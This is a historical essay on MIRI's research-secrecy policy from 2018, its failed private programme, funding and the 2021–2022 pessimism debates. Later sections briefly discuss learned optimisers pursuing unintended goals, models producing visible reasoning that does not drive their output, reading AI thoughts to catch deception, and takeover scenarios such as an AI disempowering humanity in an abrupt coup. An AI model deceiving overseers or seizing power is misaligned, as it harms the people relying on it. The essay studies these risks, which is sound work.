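3. Researchers would reach the important insights sooner if they concentrated on new work and did not feel pressure to explain and justify their intuitions.
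4. Deconfusion might lead to advances in capabilities, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Researchers could share ideas with colleagues at once and assess the dangers later, before any wider release. This helped even when the fears turned out to be silly.

Danger to the world comes into this list, but most of it concerns speed.

The policy also made sense only for an organisation that was not trying to win people over. Soares insisted that MIRI did not count outreach or field-building as alignment research. He believed that most research inspired by concern about AGI was already outreach, if one counted people who chose technical problems in order to draw others in, and that MIRI's comparative advantage was in attacking the core problems directly. He also expected deconfusion to come from small groups and to spread quickly once the concepts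 were clear. MIRI later put policy and communications ahead of research.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

To explain how deconfusion might or might not speed up AI, Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Computers round numbers off, so a long calculation can drift away from the true answer. One of the two, interval arithmetic, keeps track of this drift by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. Given a number between 4 and 9, for instance, it returns a square root between 2 and 3. Inventing it took careful thought about errors, and it is useful when a mistake would do serious harm, but it doesn't make calculations faster. If MIRI's insights were like this, they would make AI safer without making it more powerful, and MIRI ought to spread them as widely as possible once it could explain them.

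Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still use it to understand their algorithms. It cannot sort pictures of cats from other pictures by itself, and a programmer can build a neural network that does so without thinking much about probability. Like probability theory, a theory of optimisation that made alignment possible might suggest new ways to build powerful systems. In that case, Soares was much less sure that distributing it widely would do good.

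He could not tell in advance which kind of insight MIRI would find. Since the consequences of an idea can take years to emerge, he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

### Censoring one's own thoughts

The argument so far supports withholding particular results but not secrecy by default, because MIRI could have withheld whatever looked dangerous and published the rest. Soares thought this arrangement damaged the research before there was anything to withhold, because researchers who expected to publish tended to avoid ideas whose effects on capabilities they had not thought through. They rarely had, since doing so takes a lot of effort, and the ideas they avoided might include most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for. If he was right, reviewing each result just before publication comes too late, and researchers have to know from the outset that nobody will share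 what they say.

His evidence came from MIRI's own closed retreats and closed rooms, where everyone understood that ideas would not be shared outside without a long and irritating process. Researchers, including Soares, reported that they thought more freely there and brainstormed more widely. But they knew what the arrangement was for, which may have influenced their impressions, and retreats differ from ordinary work in other ways, such as having fewer interruptions. Having more ideas also doesn't necessarily mean having more good ones. The reports make the effect plausible but don't measure its size.

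David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity. In the discussion that Bensinger opened, he wrote that people in that field avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats, because doing so might prompt someone to look into those threats. He agreed that separating what one thinks about from what one discusses has a real drawback.

### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five drawbacks and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and it would give less help to researchers elsewhere. Visitors and outside scholars would be less able to offer ideas and criticism. Donors would have more trouble judging whether the work deserved support. Secrecy would also bring social and practical burdens.

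MIRI planned to work hard on recruitment, partly through a series of four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. Soares was not very worried that other researchers would lose out, because he thought they got little from MIRI's ideas at this stage. He expected the policy's other drawbacks to be felt in full. The new programme was attractive because it could absorb many more people, but from the start the policy made those people harder to find. For Agent Foundations, MIRI still mostly hired people it had got to know through visits, events and public discussion, including on LessWrong. The private work had no such public discussion to recruit from.

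These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Soares said that it looked workable by 2018 because funding was less scarce and because outreach seemed less suited to MIRI than it had before a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, which brought many AI researchers into the discussion of safety. MIRI had also seen by then how its researchers worked in private. Soares did not report any new evidence that the research was dangerous.

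### Objections

Soares argued in effect that publishing MIRI's results could be dangerous even if outsiders cannot use them yet, because an insight can be useless today and fruitful later, and nobody can easily foresee which ideas will follow it in five or ten years. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to the benefits of publishing, as Donald Hobson pointed out under Bensinger's post. He thought that many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers, and that a student who read MIRI's work and joined five years later would already have been thinking along the right lines for years. He suggested that MIRI put even rough scraps online once it was confident that they were safe.

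The policy therefore makes sense only if published ideas are more likely to do harm than to help, or if the harm would be greater than the benefit. There is some reason to expect this. Soares counted only three other dedicated alignment teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind, and he found that most people in the field looked at MIRI oddly when it got excited about logical induction. Far more people were trying to make AI powerful, so an idea useful for both purposes would have more potential users among them. However, those people were not reading MIRI's papers either.

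Soares's example of Faraday and Maxwell fits poorly with MIRI's policy, because Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday. Soares argued that Faraday had no need to promote his journal, since practical scientists could wait until Maxwell had distilled it into equations. Under a policy like MIRI's, Maxwell would have had to join Faraday's laboratory before he could read the work. Soares did invite outsiders with similar interests to get in touch or apply for a job, and he called the loss of collaboration with them a real drawback. But MIRI required anyone who worked on its most exciting projects to be in Berkeley, which considerably reduced the pool of people who might develop its ideas as Maxwell had developed Faraday's.

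MIRI's 2017 plan relied on developers, so it could also have shown its results privately to a few of them. Soares wanted to keep that option open. He was prepared to share undistilled work with a project that approached MIRI, provided it was committed to the common good, took security seriously and professed a large interest in deconfusion. He did not identify any such project.

Soares argued for both haste and secrecy, which is consistent when timelines are uncertain. He urged haste because AGI might arrive before anyone understood alignment. He conceded that the worry about capabilities matters less if AGI is near, since existing deep learning would get there before MIRI's ideas could contribute anything. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines and were very unsure of them, and he would not commit MIRI to a course that was safe only if AGI came soon. Secrecy does have a drawback if AGI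 is near. In that case, Soares wrote, most of the value of MIRI's work would lie in its direct application to deep learning, and the people building deep-learning systems would need to see it quickly.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show what the decision depends on. Suppose MIRI has a single result and must decide whether to publish it. Let *q* be the chance that outside alignment researchers build on the result, and *b* the number of months of work this saves them. Let *p* be the chance that the result helps someone advance capabilities, and *c* the number of months by which AGI then comes sooner. If a month of alignment work saved is worth as much as a month of delay, MIRI should publish when

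*q* × *b* > *p* × *c*.

If *q* = 10%, *b* = 3 months and *c* = 12 months, the expected help is 0.3 months, or about nine days. MIRI should then publish the result only if *p* is below 2.5%.

In practice the decision depends mainly on *p*, because it is the hardest to estimate. MIRI could learn something about *q* by asking other researchers what they had used. If reasonable guesses ran from 5% to 20%, the expected help would be between 0.15 and 0.6 months. Nobody can check *p* for years, and if Soares was right about how unpredictable insights are, guesses from 0.1% to 10% are all defensible. Those guesses imply an expected harm of between about 0.01 and 1.2 months, so two careful people could agree about everything else and reach opposite conclusions.

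The same figures can represent his reply about timelines. Suppose *p* is only 0.5% if AGI is near, because the idea has little time to spread, and 6% if AGI is far off.

| Illustrative figures, in months | AGI near | AGI far off |
|---|---|---|
| Expected help to alignment (*q* × *b*) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Expected cost from faster AGI (*p* × *c*) | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Net effect of publishing | +0.24 | −0.42 |

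Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should withhold the result, since publishing loses 0.09 months on average. Publishing becomes the better choice only when the chance that AGI is near exceeds about 64%. In 2017 MIRI gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would build AGI before 2035, so on these figures its caution was reasonable.

However, a month probably matters more when few are left before AGI. If there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, publishing is better if a month is worth more than 1.75 times as much in that case as when AGI is further away. If the chance is only 30%, a month would have to be worth about four times as much. The urgency Soares stressed is therefore a reason to publish, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

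The calculation leaves out MIRI's own speed, and including it can make *p* irrelevant. If writing up results and censoring their own thoughts delayed MIRI's researchers by half a month per result, publishing by default would lose more than the 0.3 months it gains, even if the danger were zero. The fear of helping capabilities slows people down whether or not it is justified. A reader who dismissed the danger could therefore still accept the policy if they believed the speed-up was large enough. Soares expected a "significant net speed-up" but gave no figure.

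Withholding results also let MIRI release them later, whereas a release could not be undone. Soares added that MIRI would be better placed to judge in future, but conceded that late release would leave others less time to build on a result and make them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it. The option to publish later is useful only if someone reconsiders the decision. In 2017 MIRI had promised a review in the autumn, but in 2018 Soares set no date for one.

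### The reception

Ben Pace, the most active commenter under Bensinger's post, thought the policy very bad for outreach and field-building but sensible for an organisation wholly devoted to research. He was persuaded mainly by the value of solitude, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who believed that three years of working alone in the 1940s had taught him to trust his own judgement over any consensus. Soares had made a similar point about early-stage science and about start-ups that work in secret, but he did not consider saving attention a major reason by itself.

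A doctoral student writing as TurnTrout understood the policy and thought it might do good, but expected to be frustrated by spending a dissertation duplicating insights that MIRI already had. In Bensinger's thread, John Maxwell saw some value in separate efforts. He cited a description of how NASA gives three independent teams the same specification and has the resulting programs vote, because the programs are unlikely to all share the same bug. Several alignment teams might catch one another's errors in the same way, but only if someone eventually compares their results, as NASA does. A closed laboratory may not allow that comparison.

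Maxwell also offered the sort of criticism that MIRI stood to lose by not publishing. In machine learning, he wrote, optimisation usually means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function, but MIRI also used the word for what an agent does when it changes the world to suit its preferences. He thought the two had little in common and that MIRI was confusing itself by treating them as the same thing. He could make this criticism only because Soares had described the idea in public.

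The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first prominent group of its kind to stop openly publishing all its findings, in a field where researchers routinely post papers online before peer review. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful "if only so that it generates data" about what happens when an organisation does this. OpenAI had already said in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

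MIRI still published some of its research. In the same month's newsletter, MIRI (2018) announced the full text of *Embedded Agency*, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski's new introduction to Agent Foundations, which discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about. Garrabrant had taken over the annual forecasts from Soares. In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions*, he used the same five-point scale but left out any research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon.

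Garrabrant forecast a 3 for research on how agents can model a world that contains them, but the published work scored 1. Decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, and work on trusting a more capable agent scored 1 against a forecast of 2. Two other categories scored 2, as he had forecast. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) warned readers not to treat these scores as a measure of MIRI's overall progress, because more of the research had stayed private than Garrabrant had predicted. MIRI described progress on the new programme as "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked. It made no public forecasts for 2019 because it could not easily predict what it would disclose.

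## 2019–2020: growth, few results and the verdict of failure

MIRI grew quickly while its main research was private. At the end of 2017, it set out to hire about ten research staff in two years. Two years later, MIRI (2019) told donors that its research team had grown by eight and that a ninth person, due in February 2020, would bring it to 20. It planned to add about ten more by the end of 2021.

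Several of the recruits were software engineers. Ben Weinstein-Raun came from the self-driving car company Cruise, and Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and OpenAI. Buck Shlegeris, previously the first employee of the recruiting company Triplebyte, split his time about equally between technical research and recruitment or outreach.

Soares had expected secrecy to make hiring harder. MIRI avoided much of this difficulty by meeting candidates in person. Most of its hires and trial staff came from its workshops for computer scientists, and it ran eight of these in 2019. According to MIRI (2018), more than 170 people applied for 30 places on a summer programme it helped to run in 2018, up from 50 applications for 20 places the year before. Open Philanthropy also gave it $150,000 to support a few skilled people while they retrained for alignment work. Recruiting this way took staff time, but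 MIRI came close to its hiring target.

Spending rose faster than MIRI had planned. It had spent about $1.9 million in 2017.

| Year | Forecast made late in the previous year | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8 million | about $3.75 million |
| 2019 | $4.8 million | about $6 million |
| 2020 | $6.8 million | slightly above $7.4 million |

Most of the money went to salaries, though the overrun in 2020 came largely from relocating staff and taking other precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. MIRI spent about $17 million over the three years. That total covers all of its work, but the research it began in 2017 was its largest focus.

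Donations kept pace with MIRI's growth. A second anonymous Ethereum investor gave $1.02 million in 2018, and by late November of that year MIRI had raised about $4.3 million and had enough in reserve to cover roughly a year and a half of expenses (MIRI, 2018).

### "Steady progress"

In the December 2019 appeal, Soares wrote that the private programme had moved more slowly than he expected, but that he had "a sense of steady progress" and felt a little less confused each week. He and his colleagues would stare at a problem for hours, realise that they had been thinking about it wrongly, and come away with a clearer view. Sometimes they found that one tool fitted several problems that had not looked alike, which merged separate pieces of theory and made the whole simpler. For example, order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, might turn out to be the right way to think about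 three problems at once.

Deconfusion would probably feel like this if it was working, but a researcher can have the same feeling while polishing a framework that produces no results, because tidier concepts are satisfying whether or not they are relevant to the problem. Soares hoped that the clearer frameworks would produce exciting results on the main obstacles to alignment, and was disappointed to have spent so much of his time clearing up his own confusion instead. He still expected such results "reasonably soon".

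Soares added that in this kind of research, years often pass between sizeable results, and that sudden runs of rapid progress sometimes follow. Much of mathematics works this way. But someone who believes this can explain away almost any year without results, and Soares did not give a date by which a lack of results would change his mind.

MIRI still thought the work very worthwhile, believed that more staff would speed it up, and asked donors for $1 million. Soares's report did not clearly support hiring more staff. He had described a shortage of understanding, which new engineers can relieve only if the researchers already know which experiments to run. Edward Kmett, the Haskell programmer hired in 2018, had moved to Berkeley and was giving the engineering projects some practical grounding, but MIRI did not say what the projects had shown.

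### Judging work that nobody can read

In 2018 Soares had predicted that donors would find it harder to decide whether MIRI deserved support. One donor, who published a long review of AI safety charities every December, had given to MIRI for many years because nobody else seemed likely to do the same work. In December 2018 the donor stopped giving because they could not continue in good faith without more disclosure, and they declined again in 2019.

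The donor did not object to secrecy in principle. If saving the world required secret research, somebody had to do it, and it was not clear that anyone was much better placed than MIRI. But an organisation might also keep its research secret because it has nothing fit to publish, because its staff enjoy believing they have exciting secrets, or because it is hiding something bad. Talented teams have spent years in isolation on pointless work. The donor suggested that large funders could read the private research and vouch for it to smaller ones, but had not heard of any such arrangement at MIRI.

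The same donor knew of a result that MIRI had withheld in 2010 for similar reasons. As far as the donor knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten it. This is slight evidence against Soares's argument that MIRI could always publish later, because MIRI would have to remember to reconsider.

A reader of the 2019 review replied that secrecy had done less harm than it seemed, because hardly anyone had checked MIRI's work when it was open. The few outsiders who engaged with it, such as the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Wei Dai, mostly said they did not see why it would succeed. Someone else recalled that the published work on logical induction had helped persuade Open Philanthropy to increase MIRI's funding. The reader granted the point and hoped MIRI would write up at least a few clear results.

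Because outsiders could not see MIRI's research, its yearly reports mattered a great deal. The same reader worried that without them, people might plan around the research for five years and then learn that MIRI's leaders had come to think it was doomed. Soares's admission of disappointment was reassuring, since a charity that wanted to mislead donors was unlikely to put bad news in a fundraising appeal. The reviewer gave it little weight either way, because charities' reports about themselves mostly differ in how much salesmanship goes into them.

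Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, up from $1.25 million a year under its 2017 grant. The 2020 contribution was about two-thirds of the support MIRI reported for the year. By then, Open Philanthropy was setting the size of its grants to MIRI by combining the judgements of a committee. A committee can pool what well-informed people think of an organisation, which is a reasonable substitute when results are unavailable, but it risks counting the same good reputation several times. The disadvantage Soares had predicted affected the donors more than MIRI, whose income grew.

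### Criticism from outside and inside

Secrecy also limited what Buck Shlegeris could say about his work at MIRI. In a November 2019 online question session, *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he described his technical work as thinking about various kinds of mathematics and writing programs related to it. He warned that he could not answer many questions about this work.

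The discussion of decision theory, on which MIRI had published, went very differently. Someone asked why academic philosophers were sceptical of MIRI's views on how an agent should choose. Shlegeris had read criticisms by the philosophers William MacAskill and Wolfgang Schwarz and found them unpersuasive, but he thought Schwarz was probably right that MIRI's paper neglected earlier work in philosophy. Other participants then argued at length about whether the two sides were asking the same question.

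They discussed a case in which an almost infallible predictor fills a transparent box. It puts in a million dollars if it predicts that you will open the box, and a bomb if it predicts that you won't. You walk in and see a bomb. People disposed to open the box whatever they see nearly always get rich, so MIRI's approach favours having that disposition and acting on it. A critic in the thread thought it could be rational to turn yourself into such a person beforehand and still be irrational to open the box now. On this view, philosophers were asking what makes a choice rational, while AI researchers wanted to know what procedure to build into a machine. A defender of MIRI answered that the two questions are closely connected, and that MIRI studied decisions to understand reasoning, not to pick a rule for machines to follow.

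Neither side won, but each had to state its assumptions more precisely. Nobody outside MIRI could have debated the private programme in this way. Soares had foreseen this drawback, which affected the programme in which MIRI had invested most.

Colleagues could in principle supply the missing criticism, since the policy was meant to let them share ideas freely. But in October 2021, Jessica Taylor wrote that during the first private research, MIRI had told her and other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because the answer might reveal that a project was secret. They were to go through an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Taylor left in 2017, so her account does not show how the larger team worked after the 2018 policy. By 2019, MIRI described itself as having a flat structure and little bureaucracy, with researchers free to form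 their own views of the problem. If some of the earlier habit survived, though, secrecy was blocking the exchange of ideas that the policy was meant to encourage.

### The research MIRI still published

One MIRI-funded researcher thought the reviewer had been too strict, because donors can judge an organisation by its public output even if they cannot see the rest. MIRI published useful work in these years, but almost all the well-known pieces came from Agent Foundations or from individual researchers with their own interests, and MIRI warned that these pieces did not represent its research as a whole.

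*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and three others, probably had the most influence on other groups. It examines trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve a goal. Training selects such a system for doing well on the training task, but its goal may be a different one that happened to produce good results. This is the machine learning version of the worry that Soares had illustrated with evolution and ice cream. Its authors included researchers from Oxford and OpenAI, and at the end of 2019 Hubinger had only recently joined MIRI's staff. Garrabrant thought the paper was as important an explanation of the difficulties of alignment as *Embedded Agency*, which he and Abram Demski expanded in 2020.

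MIRI (2020) considered two mathematical frameworks its most interesting public work of 2020. One of them, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, addresses a weakness in the usual picture of an agent, which assumes a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings, with information passing in and out. A Cartesian frame is like a table in which each row is something the agent might do, each column is something the rest of the world might do, and each cell contains the outcome. The same situation can be described by many such tables. The agent might be a whole team in one table and a single member in another, with the rest of the team counted as part of the surroundings. Garrabrant could then study how agents combine and divide without first deciding what the real agent is.

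Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner assigns probabilities to a list of hypotheses and updates them as evidence comes in, and the standard guarantees depend on the truth being on the list. A machine that is part of the world, and much smaller than it, cannot hold a complete hypothesis about it. Kosoy and Appel let the reasoner use sets of probability distributions and judge a plan by its worst case within the set. They hoped to apply the mathematics of learning to problems it had seemed unable to handle, including some in decision theory.

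Hubinger also compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them based on machine learning. For each, he asked whether it would train the system towards the right objective, whether the system would adopt that objective, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on cost and performance.

A donor might reasonably have supported MIRI for work like this. However, most of the research MIRI ran alongside its main programme was also private, and donors could not tell from the quality of the published part how the main programme was going.

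### "Largely failed"

Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, announced the change in MIRI's December 2020 strategy update. The update quoted Soares, who wrote that the search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed". By this he meant that he and Yudkowsky were no longer hopeful enough about the work to give it most of their effort.

Soares reported how much hope two senior people had left and what they would do with their own time, not that anyone had proved the approach impossible or that an important experiment had gone wrong. He was unsure whether the project had failed because of poor execution by MIRI, the inherent difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might yet rescue the projects, for example by correcting mistakes in how they had gone about the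 research. In its newsletter, MIRI wrote more mildly that it had made less concrete progress than expected and was scaling the work back.

Soares said hope was lost partly because the work was going too slowly, given when he and Yudkowsky thought AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. He argued that when work is slow enough, researchers do better to give up on it and look for projects with a real chance of getting the first AGI systems built on alignable foundations. This argument depends on how much work and time remained, but Soares gave no figures for either.

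The pandemic may have brought the decision forward. In March MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley, and many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quieter, more rural places. They found that they got feedback sooner, put more effort into experiments that could settle important disagreements, and changed direction more often. MIRI called the move away from the research it began in 2017 the biggest of these changes in direction.

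Some of the programme's staff left because MIRI was turning away from the kind of work that suited them. Others tried to rescue parts of the programme or began different experiments. MIRI had no replacement for the programme ready and was still generating possible strategies. It expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, but it held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted to have firmer plans to show donors first.

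After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, and they warned that their next projects would probably not resemble what was popular elsewhere. Their pessimism was consistent, since a setback for one approach is no evidence that its rivals work. But the failure might still have been a reason for humility about their judgement of those rivals. Soares and Yudkowsky had picked out the programme as unusually promising, and if they had overrated it, they could also have underrated another approach.

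The donor who reviewed charities had published that year's edition shortly before the announcement. The donor repeated that MIRI's policy made the organisation very difficult to evaluate, and gave no hint that the main programme was in trouble. MIRI had by then kept its research secret for two years, and the donor, one of the most diligent outside readers of its work, misidentified what had failed. In a note about the news added on 25 December, the donor described the abandoned research as work on agent foundations, which was the other programme and was continuing.

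### The missing account

No technical account of the failed research appears to have come out by December 2026. In the summer of 2018, MIRI thought it would probably describe the tiling agents problem by the end of that year, but the promised paper was not in its lists of main publications for 2019 and 2020.

Without an account of the failure, a researcher who has the same idea today may spend three years learning what MIRI already knows. Outsiders also can't tell which of the three causes Soares suggested explains the failure, and the right response depends on the cause. If MIRI's researchers executed a good idea badly, another team could try again and perhaps succeed. If the theory was wrong, other people should know which part to avoid. If the subject is simply very hard, the failure is evidence about how tractable alignment is, and it should lower everyone's hopes of finding an alternative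 to gradient descent in time.

Readers also cannot judge the non-publication policy, because MIRI has not said whether it found a harmless insight like interval arithmetic, a riskier one like probability theory, or neither. If the ideas were harmless, MIRI gave up outside criticism unnecessarily, but if they were dangerous, secrecy may have been worth that loss even though the programme failed.

A failed project can still contain dangerous ideas, and people who hope to revive it have another reason to be careful, but a useful account of the project need not include those ideas. Someone later asked MIRI to say at least what kinds of projects it had run, how many hours they took and whether any were still active. A staff member replied that MIRI had kept research closed by default for fear of speeding up AI, but that this fear was not why it didn't publish full lists of its outputs and spending.

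### Whether stopping followed from MIRI's beliefs

MIRI had stated the main beliefs behind the decision well before making it. It had announced shorter timelines in 2017, stressed haste in 2018 and admitted to disappointing results in 2019. It had not said publicly what would count as failure, though in 2018 Soares had mentioned private markers of progress. If the research missed those markers, the leaders were applying a standard they had set in advance, but nobody outside MIRI can check whether it did.

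The choice also compares fairly well with carrying on as before or putting everyone to work on rescuing the old programme. MIRI let some staff attempt the rescue and freed its leaders to look for something better, which kept the programme alive with less staff time. However, MIRI had nothing better in view. Leaders who expect little from other people's proposals should be more reluctant to give up their own, unless they are confident they can invent a new one.

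Soares still had hope in the theory, and only a year earlier he had written that long gaps between results are normal. By that standard, one more slow year should not have mattered much. But in December 2019 he had also predicted exciting results reasonably soon, and MIRI had expected a larger team to make faster progress. The team grew and MIRI spent more than $7.4 million in a year, yet it reported no such results. Though loose, these predictions were the closest thing the programme ever had to a public test, and MIRI acted on the outcome within a year.

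## 2021–2022: the search for another plan and the public case for pessimism

For about two years after its main programme failed, MIRI had no main plan. It continued smaller versions of Agent Foundations and the research it had begun in 2017, tried other ideas, and helped set up a shared workspace for groups such as Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its senior people also began to argue publicly and at length that nobody else had a workable plan either.

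Agent Foundations was still producing mathematics. The main research news in MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* was Scott Garrabrant's "Finite Factored Sets", a way to use the statistical relations among variables to infer which come earlier in time. The same newsletter reported the two largest gifts MIRI had ever received from individuals.

### Money without a deadline

An anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave MIRI about $15.6 million. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), it could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million starting in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million. MIRI was also in the second year of a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy. When it announced that grant, MIRI (2020) expected Open Philanthropy's money to cover roughly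 60% of its budget for 2020 and 2021.

MIRI's spending then fell to $5.4 million in 2022, its lowest from 2019 to 2023. At that rate, the two gifts alone would pay for more than three and a half years of work. After 2019, MIRI ran no formal fundraiser until 2025.

The gifts help explain why MIRI could spend so long searching for a replacement for its main programme. In December 2020 it had put off fundraising until it had firmer plans to show donors, but once the gifts arrived the following May, it no longer needed to show donors a plan. A poorer charity would have had to choose a plan by the next winter or shrink much faster. The gifts cannot explain why MIRI gave up the programme, because it had done so five months before they arrived.

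Money explains the direction of the search less well. MIRI's spending was lowest soon after its income peaked, whereas an organisation guided by its income would have expanded in 2021. Soares thought that MIRI lacked people who could run projects, and he said so when he offered to pay such people.

### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021 MIRI (2021) offered $1.2 million for a collection of annotated stories. Each story was to be a text adventure, in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI also wanted the writers to record their thoughts at every step, such as what each character knew and what the player was probably wondering. In MIRI's sample, a shout rings out at a magical academy. According to the writer's notes, a student called Morven has just seen a zombie, and the player's roommate, Lior, recognises Morven's voice but doesn't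 know about the zombie. Lior therefore worries aloud that Morven, a Fire mage, is about to burn the place down.

MIRI planned to train a language model to write the notes first and then the story. If this worked, a reader could predict the story from the notes, and someone who disliked the plot could change it by editing a note. The editing test matters more, since a model might learn to write plausible notes that have no effect on its story. MIRI guessed that the experiment needed about 100 stories of 300,000 words each, or some 20 years of authors' time.

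Many alignment proposals assumed that people could read an AI's thoughts well enough to catch early signs of deception. Soares had little hope for these proposals but wanted evidence about them. He wrote that he knew of no plan for a very good future "that I believe has much hope worth speaking of". He saw a little hope in a handful of plans, mostly Yudkowsky's, and he hoped the prizes would attract managers who could pursue such ideas without constant supervision.

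The announcement also gives a rare public account of how MIRI decided whether to disclose its work. Soares thought that training on visible thoughts might make models more capable, and MIRI's policy in such cases was to try the work privately first. It did so in mid-2021, but progress was too slow. MIRI then went public because others were publishing related results and the likely boost to capabilities was modest. In 2018 Soares had expected secrecy to speed up research, but this project needed many outside writers, and secrecy made them harder to find.

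MIRI later replaced its $20,000 prizes for the first complete stories with a flat rate of $10 a step, or about $10,000 for a full-length story, and closed the project in May 2024. The period's other large attempt was a research push in 2020 and 2021. In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal view recalled that the push had many people behind it, and thought it had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

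### The conversations of late 2021

MIRI's arguments with other researchers produced more visible results. MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) announced a series of nearly unedited chat logs in which Yudkowsky debated alignment researchers including Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano. MIRI ended the series with a discussion between Yudkowsky and Rohin Shah, then invited questions from the public. Publishing the logs largely fitted the 2018 policy, since explaining why other people's ideas would fail is unlikely to speed up AI.

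Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about what had to happen for humanity to survive. Ngo mostly argued for getting better at overseeing AI systems before they reach AGI, so that people catch failures early and the careful projects stay ahead. Yudkowsky thought this would not be enough, because he expected alignment to be harder and progress more sudden. Like Ngo, Christiano expected a more gradual transition than Yudkowsky did, with powerful and useful systems in wide use before any could overthrow humanity.

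Neither side persuaded the other. The logs gave outsiders a much clearer view of MIRI's beliefs than at any time since 2018, but most of the argument was about claims about the future that no experiment could yet test.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) summarised the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a strategy that could plausibly work. In Ladish's summary, the post also claimed that the right response is to maximise the log odds of survival, and that the way to do that is to think of oneself as helping humanity die with more dignity.

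If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, called a bit. Moving from a 1% chance to just under 2% adds one bit, and so does moving from 50% to 67%. Someone who thinks the situation nearly hopeless can therefore still add about one bit by doubling a very small chance of survival.

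Log odds rise whenever the probability rises, so this measure never favours a smaller chance of survival over a larger one. It mainly affects how people reason when the chance looks small. Yudkowsky worried about people who assume a piece of good luck because everything is lost without it, and then plan as though it were certain. If someone makes three independent assumptions like this, each with a one in five chance of being true, there is less than a 1% chance that all three are true and the plan fits the real situation. He thought real luck would probably come from somewhere unexpected, and that people who had kept facing the facts would be best placed to use it.

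The post was serious. According to a later clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, only the title and the last answer in the post's Q&A were jokes. In that answer, Yudkowsky half pretended that everything before it was an April Fools' joke. He also presented the post as a preview of what he might have to say later if things became desperate, so that the message would not come as a shock. He had said much the same, without the joke, the previous November.

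Some readers asked whether MIRI had really changed its strategy and how Yudkowsky's recent writing related to its research. The answer in the clarification was that neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of framing it is a strategy. This was true, but MIRI had largely caused the confusion. It had announced no strategy since the end of 2020, so readers didn't know its plans and had difficulty recognising a joke about them.

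Other readers understood the post but disliked it. Jeffrey Ladish accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument, but he found the framing depressing and doubted it would help him improve the odds. He preferred to think in terms of "outs," which in card games are the cards that could still win the game for a losing player. His objection was about morale, and people can reasonably differ about what motivates them.

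### What Yudkowsky meant by failure

Two months later Yudkowsky gave the technical reasons for his pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points. He called it poorly organised, and published it because he had failed several times to write something better.

Yudkowsky set a low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that could carry out some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not require proof of safety or a system that shared human values exactly. He also thought the problem could be solved, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

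Yudkowsky compared the missing textbook to a discovery about neural networks. For decades, most researchers passed signals through a complicated function, the sigmoid, which made networks with many layers hard to train. The field eventually found and adopted a far simpler function, which outputs the larger of its input and zero and works much better. Yudkowsky expected alignment to have similarly simple solutions, but he expected humanity to face AGI without having found them.

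Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, replied within weeks with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which lists 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that no existing alignment plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. He also endorsed maximising the log odds of success.

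### One critical attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures, and Yudkowsky accepted that they could do so with weak AI systems. But he argued that above some level of ability, a misaligned system could kill everyone, leaving no one to learn from the failure. Developers would have to get alignment right on their first attempt at this level, using methods they had tested only on systems too weak to be dangerous. They would also have little time. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after one developer became able to destroy the world, five others could too.

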